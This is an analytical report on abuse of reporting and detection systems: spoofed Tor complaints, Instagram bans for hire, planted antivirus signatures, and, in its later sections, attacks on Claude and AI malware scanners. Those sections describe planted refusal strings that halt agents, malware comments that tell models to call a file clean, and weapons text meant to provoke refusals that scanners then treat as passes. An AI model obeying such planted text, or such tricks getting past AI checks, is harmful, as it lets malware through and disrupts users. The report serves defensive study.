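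Some of the complaints had very little evidence. Proulx (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, described one sent to his laboratory at MIT that rested on three SYN packets. Many of the complaints came from a company called WatchDog Cyber Defense. In a message quoted by Corallo (2024) in *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports*, relay operator Pierre Bourdon asked other network operators to ignore the company's reports. The company had told Bourdon that it looked up source addresses on VirusTotal, which showed them as infected with malware. This resembles the way antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts. If false complaints put an address on a blocklist, the listing can seem to confirm the next complaint. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reported that the company later began working on a way to recognise forged addresses.

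Relay operators could show that something was wrong because their incoming traffic contained replies to connections they had never opened. But the replies came from the machines the attacker had contacted, so they did not reveal where the forged packets started. *Someone is attacking Tor right now* links to a post by Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, who said he was working with partners to "triangulate the true origin" and get it disconnected. On 7 November, the Tor Project announced in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024) that Morris and anonymous contributors had helped identify the source and shut it down. The announcement did not name the attacker or explain the tracing method, and readers who asked about both in the comments under *Defending the Tor network* got no public answer.

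Complaints kept arriving for a while. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, had warned operators to expect this while hosting companies worked through their backlogs. One operator then received a complaint about nine connection attempts made on 5 and 6 November. Other operators suspected that the forgery was continuing. One of them had started a relay after the announcement and was already seeing unexplained replies on it, but none on machines that had never run Tor. Some of the replies may have been unrelated to the forgery, since about ten genuine relays used port 22.

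The Tor Project said the attack took only a few relays offline temporarily and had no effect on Tor's users. The number of relays lost is uncertain because most operators were not on the mailing list where people reported losses. One person on the list had lost ten servers at once and recovered two, but thought that having so many very cheap servers might itself have looked like abuse. Another said a hosting company had shut down a relay without sending a message.

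*Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) had described a remedy more than 24 years earlier. It recommended that a network discard packets from its customers if the source addresses are not ones those customers should be using. The filtering has to happen near the sender, because a large carrier further along can't tell which addresses to expect. The network that installs the filter pays for it, but the benefit goes mostly to others. Dingledine pointed out that the attack needs only one hosting provider that doesn't filter.

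*Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of internet measurements and found that a growing number of networks carried packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet, such as those reserved for private use. It cites an earlier study in which 72% of the members of a large European exchange point sent such packets. The figures suggest that many networks still filter poorly, although a network that lets these packets through doesn't necessarily let customers forge a Tor relay's address.

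Hosting companies can protect their customers without waiting for every other network to improve. They can refuse to suspend a server on the evidence of SYN packets alone and ask for logs of a completed connection. Morris advised them to ignore complaints about port 22 for a published list of Tor addresses. That was a reasonable emergency measure, although it would also have hidden a real break-in on one of those servers. Corallo discarded complaints from any network that didn't answer requests for more information. He said this removed nearly all the worthless reports and let him deal with real abuse.

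### Instagram bans for hire

On social platforms, people send false reports themselves, sometimes for money. Vice found a seller on an underground forum who charged $60 to get an Instagram account banned and claimed to have been in the business since 2020. Another charged €5 to €30, depending on the number of followers. The $60 seller would copy the target's name, photograph and biography onto a verified account, then report the target as an impostor. The seller said one report was enough to get the target's account removed.

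Getting an account back could cost far more. One victim showed Vice an offer to restore an account for $3,500 to $4,000. The two accounts behind the ban and the one offering to reverse it all followed each other on Instagram. Instagram said it was investigating the services. It had recently introduced a 24-hour wait before a banned user could try to recover an account, which gave extortionists a day to approach victims who had no official remedy.

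ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who boasted of making about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts. More than half a dozen people with a combined 45 million followers said they had lost their accounts, temporarily or permanently, shortly after OBN threatened to report them. Kay Jenkins, a model and estate agent in Miami, paid $5,000 to get her account back. When Meta, Instagram's owner, took it down again, she paid another $8,000 to someone she believed to be a Meta employee but who was actually OBN.

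Sellers have a reason to exaggerate their powers. Meta told ProPublica that OBN had some short-term success in abusing its reporting systems, but more often took money by falsely claiming to control bans. The company removed dozens of accounts linked to OBN. In March 2023, it sent a cease-and-desist letter to a Las Vegas man whose bank account had received payments meant for OBN. The man denied being OBN. Soon afterwards, OBN announced that the ban service was over.

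Meta also said it had improved its account-recovery tools and given more users access to human support staff. In February 2023 it announced a paid subscription that included verification and support from a real person. The subscription might help someone who earns thousands of dollars a month on Instagram, but it makes customers pay for protection against misuse of Meta's own reporting system.

### Mass reporting of critics and minorities

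In mass reporting, people or accounts coordinate false complaints, usually to silence someone. *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (Facebook, 2020) accuses two Bangladeshi organisations of working together to report activists, journalists and religious minorities for fictitious violations, including nudity, terrorism and copyright infringement. They also hacked some of their targets' accounts.

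Facebook, now Meta, began developing a policy against mass reporting in early 2021. In July it removed a Vietnamese group called E47, which had mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. In December, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the removal of another Vietnamese network, whose members had sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against critics of the government.

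In the second quarter of 2022, the company removed a larger network in Indonesia of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*, say it mainly targeted people in the Wahhabi Muslim community, accusing them of hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. Members replaced letters with numbers when they discussed their targets, to avoid detection. Like the Instagram sellers, they sometimes copied real people's accounts and reported the originals as fakes. Later that year, Meta removed a network in Bolivia that combined mass reporting with fake accounts praising the government. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, link it to the government and the ruling party.

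Meta first investigates these networks by hand, partly to avoid punishing innocent users, and then feeds their common tactics into its automated detection. It removes a whole network at once, which makes it harder for the members to return. Viet Tan, a pro-democracy group, complained in *Harmful network targets Vietnamese civil society* that a later campaign by automated accounts continued even though many of the targets had reported it. The group also said that internal Facebook documents released in 2021 linked the earlier Vietnamese activity to the country's government and military with medium to high confidence.

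### Does the number of reports decide the outcome?

When attackers try to get an account closed, the choice of accusation seems to matter more than the number of reports. The $60 seller claimed to need only one report. Another attacker falsely reported self-harm, which a platform may feel obliged to act on quickly. In 2021, a member of the same underground community got the account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "memorialised", a setting that locks the accounts of people who have died. Instagram reversed it within an hour.

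A false impersonation report is effective because the attacker supplies part of the evidence. The reviewer compares two accounts that look alike, and the fake one has a verification badge. The back-dated copies of newspaper articles work in much the same way.

The number of reports may still matter, even if the platform never counts them. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 1% of false reports. If 300 false reports each receive an independent review, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The true chance would be lower because real reviews are not fully independent: reviewers see the same post and follow the same rules. A platform can remove most of the advantage of sending many reports by combining reports about the same thing into one review.

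Large numbers of reports might also make an account less visible without closing it. In AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia*, a marketing professional said a Facebook representative had confirmed that this could happen to frequently reported accounts. That evidence is second-hand, as are the sellers' boasts. Vice found a free script that automatically filed repeated reports and stopped after about 40 to stay under Instagram's limit, so some attackers evidently thought that sending many reports helped. Nobody outside the platforms has the data to compare success rates by number and type of report.

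### What the EU requires of platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) sets rules for both the people who report material and the people whose accounts are harmed as a result. It has applied in full since February 2024.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reasoned notices | Hosting services must provide an easy way to report illegal content. A notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location and include a statement of good faith. The sender normally gives a name and email address. |
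| Statement of reasons | The service must tell the affected user what it has restricted, the facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. It must also say whether it acted on a notice. |
| Internal appeal | Online platforms must accept free appeals for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the appeals, and automation alone can't decide them. |
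| Out-of-court settlement | Users can take a dispute to a certified independent body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform. |
| Trusted flaggers | Platforms must give priority to notices from organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and accuracy. The regulator can withdraw this status. |
| Misuse | After a warning, platforms must stop processing notices for a reasonable period from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The same applies to unfounded appeals. |

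The statement of reasons and the appeal probably help victims most. Jenkins learned by chance, months later, who had got her account suspended. A statement of reasons might not have named that person, since a service discloses a reporter's identity only where strictly necessary. But it should have told her which rule she had supposedly broken. These rights also cover decisions made under a platform's own rules, so they apply to a ban for impersonation even if the platform never decides anything illegal happened.

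The rule on misuse is narrower, covering only notices of illegal content, whereas many of the reports described above accused people of breaking the platform's own rules. It also applies only to frequent senders, so it wouldn't cover someone who succeeds with one report, or a thousand accounts that send one each. A platform has to recognise such accounts as a group, as Meta tries to do.

The Act would not have helped the Tor operators much either. Its right to an internal appeal applies to online platforms, which make users' material available to the public, not to companies that only rent out servers. Small platforms are also mostly exempt.

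### What the reversal figures show

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* reported that platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. This was about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had contested through internal appeals, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Independent settlement bodies reviewed far fewer cases, just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025, the period given in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*.

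The figures show that platforms make many mistakes and that appealing is often worthwhile. They don't show that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case. They also leave out users who gave up, never understood they could appeal, or paid someone like OBN instead.

The totals don't show how many reversals followed a deliberate attack, because a platform may also reverse a decision when its software misclassified a joke or someone reported the wrong post by mistake. Electron Libre interpreted the same data mainly as evidence that automated moderation had become stricter, which would produce false positives without any user reports. Platforms could make the data more useful by publishing separate reversal rates for decisions that began with a user's report, broken down by type of accusation. They already have to record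 in the statement of reasons whether a decision followed a notice, so they have some of the information needed.

### Keeping the channel open to real victims

Any obstacle to false reports can also stop genuine ones. If a platform waited for ten complaints before acting, a person with a stalker but no followers to add complaints might get no help. A strict limit on reports from a group could block reports from several witnesses to the same threat. Requiring reporters to reveal their names to the person they accuse would deter many of them, because they would risk the kind of exposure faced by the YouTube user whose counter-notice revealed a home address.

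The European Commission has pressed platforms to make reporting easier. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's preliminary findings, describes accessible reporting and effective appeals as core duties under the Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue for failing to provide them. A platform that made its reporting form slow and confusing to deter attackers would therefore risk a fine and make it harder for victims to report abuse.

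Platforms can run some checks for false reports without making reporting harder. Before closing an account for impersonation, Instagram could compare when the two accounts adopted their current names and photographs. An attacker can copy a profile in minutes but can't change the platform's record of when that happened. When no such record can settle an accusation, a platform can hide the disputed post at once and have a person review the case before closing the account.

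## Test strings that stop a scanner or a language model

Some filter makers publish a harmless text that always triggers their filter, so customers can check that the filter works. Anyone who can get that text into something the filter reads can also trigger it, without inventing an accusation or deceiving a reviewer.

### The EICAR test file

The EICAR test file is a line of 68 printable characters that antivirus vendors have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. Members of CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers, created it in the early 1990s for the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR). *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) says its creators wanted something a helpdesk operator could read to a customer over the telephone. The file is also a working program for DOS, the operating system PCs used before Windows, that only displays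 its own name.

EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing antivirus software with a real virus to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Grooten's *Throwback Thursday* (2018) reports that Virus Bulletin's laboratory scans the EICAR file as one of its first steps when setting up a product.

The original definition required antivirus products to detect any file that started with the 68 characters, but it didn't limit what could follow them. In May 2002, a worm called Bat/Bwg.a@MM exploited this by putting the test string at the top of its code. The worm was a batch file, a list of commands that the computer runs in order. The string caused an error message, and the computer then ran the malicious commands below it. *The Winds of Change* (Willems, 2003) reports that many products mistook the worm for the harmless test file. Some products had also made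 the opposite mistake, flagging harmless files that contained the string in the middle.

EICAR first proposed that the test file should be exactly 68 bytes long. Most antivirus experts thought the wording was still too loose, so Willems gathered suggestions from more than 40 people in the industry and combined them into a new definition, which EICAR published on 1 May 2003. The file must start with the 68 characters. Only blank characters, such as spaces and line breaks, may follow them, and the whole file may not exceed 128 characters. (EICAR's website still prints the "exactly 68 bytes" wording just above the sentence that allows 128.)

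Willems wrote that the definition was meant to make it "impossible to use the EICAR test file in a malicious way". A file that meets the definition has no room for a worm or for valuable data, so an attacker who plants the string in a customer database can't make a compliant scanner delete the database. Harley and colleagues were slightly more cautious, and thought the definition nearly eliminated the danger of hidden malware and reduced the danger of false positives, such as a scanner flagging a Word document that quotes the string.

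The rule protects only people whose scanners follow it. Hexacorn's *A few things about EICAR that you may be not aware of…* describes attackers entering the string as a user name or password, or as the "user agent", the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. The server copies the entry into a log, and an antivirus product then deletes the log. This trick was in the news in 2017, but Hexacorn said it was already old. A log with other entries in it doesn't meet the 2003 definition, so any scanner that still deleted one in 2017 wasn't following the rule.

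### Virus signatures planted in harmless data

EICAR's rule covers only its own test string. An attacker can plant part of a real virus's signature, as someone did in the altered files sent to Microsoft in 2013, and the industry has not agreed on where in a file a scanner should flag such a signature.

In May 2014, Microsoft Security Essentials, a free antivirus product, began reporting a virus called Stoned in the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions. Stoned dated from 1987 and had spread on floppy disks. Bitcoin Wiki's *DOS/STONED incident* explains that the blockchain contained only the virus's signature and that even the full virus could not have run there.

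The security researcher Didier Stevens traced the signature to transactions recorded on 4 April, about six weeks before the reports. According to Softpedia's *There is no risk to the user, just recurring antivirus detection*, products from ClamAV and AVG also flagged the transactions. Each time an antivirus product deleted the file that held them, the Bitcoin software downloaded it again. Users could not permanently remove the signature, because everyone who runs the full Bitcoin software keeps the same record and nobody can edit an old entry.

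Microsoft soon changed its product to stop flagging the blockchain while still detecting the real virus. Bitcoin developers suggested scrambling the stored data so that scanners would not recognise signatures in it. In the discussion *MS Security Essentials reporting false positives in the Bitcoin blockchain*, started by zorked (2014), a commenter was amused that malware hides the same way. Microsoft's change dealt with one signature in one product, whereas scrambling would also protect against signatures planted later.

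It is unclear whether anyone did this on purpose. The Register's *Bitcoin blockchain allegedly infected by ancient 'Stoned' virus* (2014) describes it as probably an accident, since Stoned was such an old virus. But Stevens pointed out that people write messages into the blockchain by disguising them as payment addresses, and lose the coins they send there. A deliberate prank would therefore have cost money, though perhaps not much.

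*Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could find suitable signatures automatically, without reverse-engineering the antivirus product. The method alters part of a known malware file and scans it again. If the scanner no longer flags the file, the altered part contained bytes that the signature matches.

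Testing a one-megabyte file one byte at a time would take about a million scans. The researchers instead altered large blocks and subdivided only those where the change stopped the scanner from detecting the file. If a signature depends on 20 bytes and each block is split in half, this takes fewer than 800 scans. They then compared the results for different samples of the same malware to find which bytes could vary.

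The researchers tested the method on 9,969 malware files with the open-source scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products. On average, they could reconstruct 38% of the signatures as byte patterns. Another 54% were fingerprints of whole files or large sections, which can't be used for this attack, and the method failed on the remaining 8%. ClamAV publishes its signatures, so the researchers could compare their reconstructions with the originals. About half matched almost perfectly.

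The researchers then inserted the byte patterns into harmless Windows programs, without regard to position. The scanners flagged 68% of the planted patterns, so about a quarter of all the signatures studied could be planted in an unrelated program. ClamAV flagged 95% of its planted patterns, while one commercial product flagged 23% and seemed to check whether the surrounding code made sense.

In three demonstrations, each against a different product, the planted text did real damage:

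- The attacker tried to log in to a server using a signature as the user name. The server recorded the failed attempt, and ClamAV removed the log, along with the evidence of earlier password guessing.
- The attacker sent one email containing a signature to a user of Thunderbird, which stores a whole inbox in one file. The antivirus product could delete or quarantine the entire inbox.
- A website set a cookie with a signature as its name. The antivirus product blocked Chrome's cookie database, which forced the user to log in to other sites again and gave the attacker a chance to interfere.

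A second antivirus product on the mail server might not help, since only about 5% of the signatures would also have triggered another vendor's product. Wressnegger and colleagues recommended tying signatures to particular file types and keeping certain files out of quarantine. They also suggested that applications store content from different senders separately. Apple Mail, for example, gives each email its own file, so an attacker's email can cause the loss of only that email. This doesn't work for a login log, which is useful because it puts everyone's attempts in one place.

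The attack still worked years later on widely used products. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, Bar and Cohen (2024) made Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's software delete web-server logs by sending the server a request that contained a signature. SafeBreach, the security company where they worked, reported that an attacker could also register on a website with a signature as the user name and make the antivirus product delete the site's whole customer database. Microsoft issued two fixes in 2023, but Bar and Cohen bypassed both. Microsoft then made further changes and said its approach balanced the risks well. Kaspersky planned improvements but did not accept that this was a security vulnerability.

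Some products were harder to trick. Trend Micro's, for example, reacted to a signature only at the beginning of a file, where EICAR also requires its test string to appear. Bar and Cohen warned that fixing such false positives can create a new way for malware to evade detection. Bat/Bwg.a@MM had exploited the same weakness in 2002 by including a string that scanners had been programmed to treat as harmless.

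### Claude's refusal string

Anthropic gave developers a test string for a similar reason. Applications often display Claude's answer as the model writes it. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier can stop the answer partway if it detects a breach of Anthropic's rules. The application then has an unfinished answer and a "refusal" code, but no message to show the user. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* offered a string that triggers a refusal, so developers could check that their software handles one without having to write a dangerous prompt.

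The page also warned that Claude would keep refusing until the developer removed or changed the message that caused the refusal. An application usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the string would reach the classifier every time. In a shared chat, one participant could therefore post the string and stop Claude for everyone until someone removed it from the history.

The string also worked in text that the user had not written. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, says an attacker could put it in places such as support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and documents retrieved by a search tool. In January 2026, Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what the page was seemed to be enough to stop Claude. She expected people to use the string against web scrapers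 and in malware.

Site owners used the string to keep Claude out. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of his site because he was getting a lot of spam written by language models. In his tests, Claude ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs, and it worked only inside the HTML tag for code. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so he expected the change to take a few days to work. cerement suggested that programmers put the string in CLAUDE.md, the file where Anthropic's coding tool looks for a project's instructions, but worried that the file would make people think an AI had written the project.

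Unlike someone who attacks a competitor's log or database, these owners were protecting their own work, but they could still disrupt a user who had done nothing wrong. Someone who asked Claude about one of Aphyr's articles in the middle of a long conversation could no longer continue it, and would see a notice about "safety filters" with no indication that the site's owner had planned the interruption.

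In another case, somebody put the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an AI agent built on Claude, with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". The agent, clawtom, wrote in *The Refusal String Attack* that its scheduled sessions failed whenever they fetched the page. The logs showed usage policy violations, not errors, so the operator suspected the agent's own behavior and first removed its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept failing, probably because the string was already in the saved history. It took twelve hours to find the cause, and the operator then cleared the history and added code to replace the string before it reached the model.

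The string could also help someone escape an automated check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of a system that asks Claude to assess a document or source code. If the author hides the string in a footer or comment, the run can end before any checks take place, and the record may look like a normal completion. A false positive in Claude's safeguard would then cause a false negative in the audit. Olejnik recommends marking such a document "assessment incomplete" and examining it by another method.

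Frichette also cites malware that carried the string, presumably to prevent anyone from using Claude to analyse it.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its system by May 2026 so that the string no longer caused a refusal. A mid-May version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer included the string. Developers lost a convenient test, although they can simulate a refusal in their own test software without calling Claude.

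Anthropic kept the rule that developers must reset a conversation after a genuine refusal. By November 2026, according to its documentation, again titled *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal came with a category and an explanation, and an application could automatically retry the request on another Claude model. The documentation warned that the system reports a refusal as a successful response, so an operator who monitors only error rates won't notice it. The explanation might have shortened the agent's twelve-hour search, but only if the operator had recorded it.

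### Position, source and consequences

The three kinds of trigger differ most in where they count and how much they can damage:

| | EICAR test file since 2003 | Planted virus signature | Claude's string before its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it counts | At the start of a file of up to 128 characters with nothing else in it but blanks | Anywhere in a file, for many products | In prompts and in outside content, with some exceptions on web pages |
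| Who may supply it | Anyone | Anyone who can get text into a file that the product scans | Anyone who can get text into something Claude reads |
| What happens after detection | The product usually blocks or quarantines the test file | The product may delete or block a whole log, inbox or database | Claude stops, and keeps refusing while the string is in the conversation |

EICAR lets anyone supply its string and relies on the other two limits, position and length, for safety. Anthropic could not simply have copied those limits, because a conversation has no natural equivalent of a separate 128-character file. An application may combine the user's question, a web page and several earlier answers in one request. Anthropic could have accepted the string only when it was the entire first message of a conversation. Developers could then have run their tests, and the string would have had no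 effect inside a web page, although a user could still have pasted it in to stop their own session.

A commenter in the forum thread *Blocking Claude* proposed instead that the string should work in a prompt sent directly to Claude but not in the results of a tool, such as a web search. This would have protected the agent that read its Wikipedia talk page, but not an application that pasted a support ticket into the prompt, since Anthropic's system would have had no reliable way to tell the customer's words from the developer's. A separate test setting in the request would have been safer, because a customer or a web page can't normally change an application's settings.

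Frichette calls the string an "integration risk" rather than a vulnerability in Claude. He says the risk arises when developers put untrusted content into prompts without safeguards. This view has some merit, since the documentation told developers how to recover from a refusal, and removing one known string from incoming text is easy. An application that lets strangers' text into its prompts also has worse problems, such as hidden instructions that the model might follow.

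However, an agent that browses the web has to read strangers' text. Frichette also says the string affected Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, so Anthropic had not stopped untrusted content from triggering it even in its own product. Resetting the conversation, the documented remedy, would have helped only until the agent fetched the same page again, much as the Bitcoin software kept downloading the file that the antivirus product had deleted. Application developers could have reduced the damage by each adding a filter, but Anthropic could solve the problem for all of them by withdrawing the string.

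Withdrawing the test string did not stop people from provoking refusals with other text. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (June 2026) described malware that opened with text about weapons. Such text has no fixed wording for a filter to search for.

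## Malware that uses forbidden text to stop AI scanners

The malware that Schneier described belongs to Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that spread through packages. Packages are code that programmers download and build into their own software. An infected package steals passwords and access keys from a programmer's computer, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. In June 2026, the attackers behind a variant called Hades put a long comment about biological and nuclear weapons at the top of its main file. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text had no effect on the malware, but a language model checking the file would read it and might refuse to continue.

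### The comment in the Hades packages

The security company Socket was the first to report Hades, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades* describes 37 malicious files in 19 packages. A day later, Socket reported 23 more infected package versions, described in Boychenko's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. According to SC Media, Socket had by then counted 473 malicious files since 1 June across PyPI and npm, the equivalent collection for JavaScript. That total covers the whole campaign, but researchers have described the comment in only some of the files.

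*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) examines six packages, used by geneticists and other biomedical researchers, that the attackers published within a minute on 8 June. The attackers left the readable Python code alone and altered a compiled component, which launched a JavaScript file as soon as a program loaded the package. The file was about 5.4 megabytes. Its opening comment took up lines 1 to 99, and all the working code was on line 101.

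The comment reads like a jailbreak, a message meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules, but the attackers probably wanted the model to refuse. Raj interpreted the text as padding, meant to fill the part of the file that an AI tool reads first. Socket's researchers thought it could cause a refusal, confuse the model or make it reach a verdict too early. The attackers haven't explained themselves, but padding alone wouldn't explain why they chose this subject, since any 99 lines would have filled the space.

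### GuardBreaker

In August 2026, the antivirus company ESET reported the same idea in a much smaller file. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used a Windows script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. The script's author had added a comment containing a short request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

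UAC-0099 usually attacks transport and energy organisations and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. ESET took the comment as a sign that the group thought its target might use AI in its defences. In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA or Wireshark, two programs that analysts use to study malware. But the comment is weak evidence that this particular target used AI, because adding one takes almost no effort.

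UAC-0099 may have copied the idea from reports on Hades published more than two months earlier. Malware authors do copy such comments. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces one to FRUITSHELL, a malicious script from January 2025 that told AI tools it was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the security group Cisco Talos found that comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

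### Why provoke a refusal instead of asking for a clean verdict?

FRUITSHELL's comment was meant to produce a false negative directly, by persuading the model that the file was safe. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a similar attempt in a malware prototype uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The prototype contained text instructing any model that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers tested the text on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the request.

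Too much persuasion can also make detection more likely. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) added comments claiming the code was safe to 100 malicious or abusive scripts, then had seven models judge the scripts across 18,400 requests. When the comments made up less than 1% of a file, the average detection rate fell from 67% to 53%. When they made up more than a quarter of it, detection rose to 99%, because the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

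An attacker can provoke a refusal without deceiving the model, because the guardrail only has to recognise a forbidden subject, as its developer intended. The attackers behind the wider Shai-Hulud campaign seem to have tried both provoking refusals and deceiving models. ESET cites another company's finding that one of the campaign's files contained instructions for models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

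### How a refusal becomes a clean result

The attack works in four steps:

1. A scanner sends the model its instructions, such as to act as a malware analyst, followed by the suspicious file. The model receives both as one continuous text.
2. A guardrail checks that text and finds what looks like a request for help with weapons.
3. The guardrail stops the analysis, and the scanner receives a refusal.
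4. The scanner looks for a warning in the reply, finds none and passes the file.

A programmer can easily let a refusal count as a pass when writing the code that interprets the model's reply. Suppose a scanner blocks a package only when the reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal without that word lets the package through. Monitoring may not reveal the problem, because some services, including Anthropic's, report a refusal as a successful response.

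The comment does ask for something forbidden, but people using the scanner only want to know whether the file is dangerous. That request is harmless, so the guardrail produces a false positive by blocking it. The scanner then lets the harmful file through, which is a false negative. In the earlier attacks on printer software, business bids and T-shirt shops, the attacker wanted the harmless item blocked. Here the block helps the attacker only if the scanner treats it as a sign that the file is safe.

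Anthropic could withdraw Claude's refusal string, which some malware had carried, but it can't stop its guardrails from reacting to nuclear weapons.

David Cohen (2026) points out in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a guardrail checking a whole file will react to the comment wherever it is. Putting the comment first helps the attacker against tools that read a file in order or look only at the beginning. A tool that read only the first 100 lines of the Hades file would have seen no working code.

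The file's size is a separate obstacle. Its 5.4 million characters come to more than 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at about four characters per token, which is too many for some models to read at once. *CASHEWS* (2026) cites a 4.5-megabyte file from the same campaign and says that AI detectors often skip such files. In Cloudflare's test, models detected nearly all malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes, but only 12% to 18% of those larger than three megabytes. An AI scanner could therefore have missed the Hades file even without the comment.

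### JFrog's test

Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, tested a file from an npm package in the Shai-Hulud campaign. The file began with text imitating classified documents about weapons. He gave the file to several models through their chat websites and programming interfaces (APIs), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | A guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode |
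| Gemini | The chat version identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked the response over the API |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | The models read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden malicious code |

Gemini's result shows that testing a model in a chat window can be misleading. Automated scanners normally use the API, so a security team that tried the file on Gemini's website and got a good answer could have wrongly concluded that its scanner was safe.

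In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code, the attempt to disguise it and even the planted text before a guardrail replaced the partial answer with a refusal. The model hadn't mistaken the file for a harmless one. An application that saved each answer as it arrived might have kept some of those findings.

Cohen concluded that the results depended on whether a guardrail stood in front of the analysis, not on which model was smarter. The half-finished answers support this for the blocked models. The successful models' results are harder to interpret, because a guardrail that examined the file and correctly let it through would have produced the same result as no guardrail. If a guardrail did let the file through, AI providers could keep one without losing the analysis.

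The test used one file in the first half of June 2026, so it can't show how often the trick works. Cohen expected the results to change as companies adjusted their guardrails.

### Results from other tests

A few months earlier, Claude had handled similar text without difficulty. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 between 22 March and 5 April by adding inactive text to a harmless JavaScript program. Some of the text concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In all seven tests of inactive text, Claude recognised it as unused code or an attempt at manipulation and continued its analysis.

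These were single runs that used a harmless program and different text from Cohen's, and Anthropic may have changed its safeguards since his test. In another of Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, the program also contained readable functions that behaved like malware, and Claude refused to help in all three runs. This suggests that a guardrail may react more strongly to weapons text in a file that already looks dangerous, although neither researcher tested the text and the malware-like code both separately and together.

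*Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that comments and code that never runs could make older models refuse to analyze a program or misread it. The paper proposed this as a way for companies to protect their source code.

Fetterman published the broadest later test in October 2026. Cisco Talos had collected 84 malware samples from four families that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The most effective techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure also covers comments like FRUITSHELL's that claim the file is safe, so it isn't a refusal rate. A 35% chance would be too low for an attacker with only one opportunity, but it could be useful to one whose worm publishes hundreds of infected files.

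No published repeat of Cohen's test shows whether Claude or Gemini would still block the file. Anthropic retrained its biology filter in August 2026, but this might not have helped, because the retraining concerned benign biology questions and the planted text openly asks for weapons. A guardrail would have to detect that the request came from the file and not from the user before it could let the analysis continue.

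### Has the trick let malware through?

Nobody has publicly shown that forbidden text has gotten malware past a commercial AI scanner. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that reports on GuardBreaker don't name any model or security product that it defeated. Cohen showed that the text could stop an analysis, but didn't test whether a commercial scanner would then approve the package.

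Raj found that stolen data began arriving in the Hades attackers' GitHub account within 20 minutes of the six packages' release, so the malware had apparently run on somebody's computer. Programmers often install packages without scanning them, so the theft doesn't mean an AI scanner had approved the malware.

If the trick worked, it would also be hard to notice. A scanner that recorded a refusal as a clean result would raise no alarm. To find the missed malware, its operator would have to search the scanner's old replies for refusals and check those files again, but might not have kept the replies.

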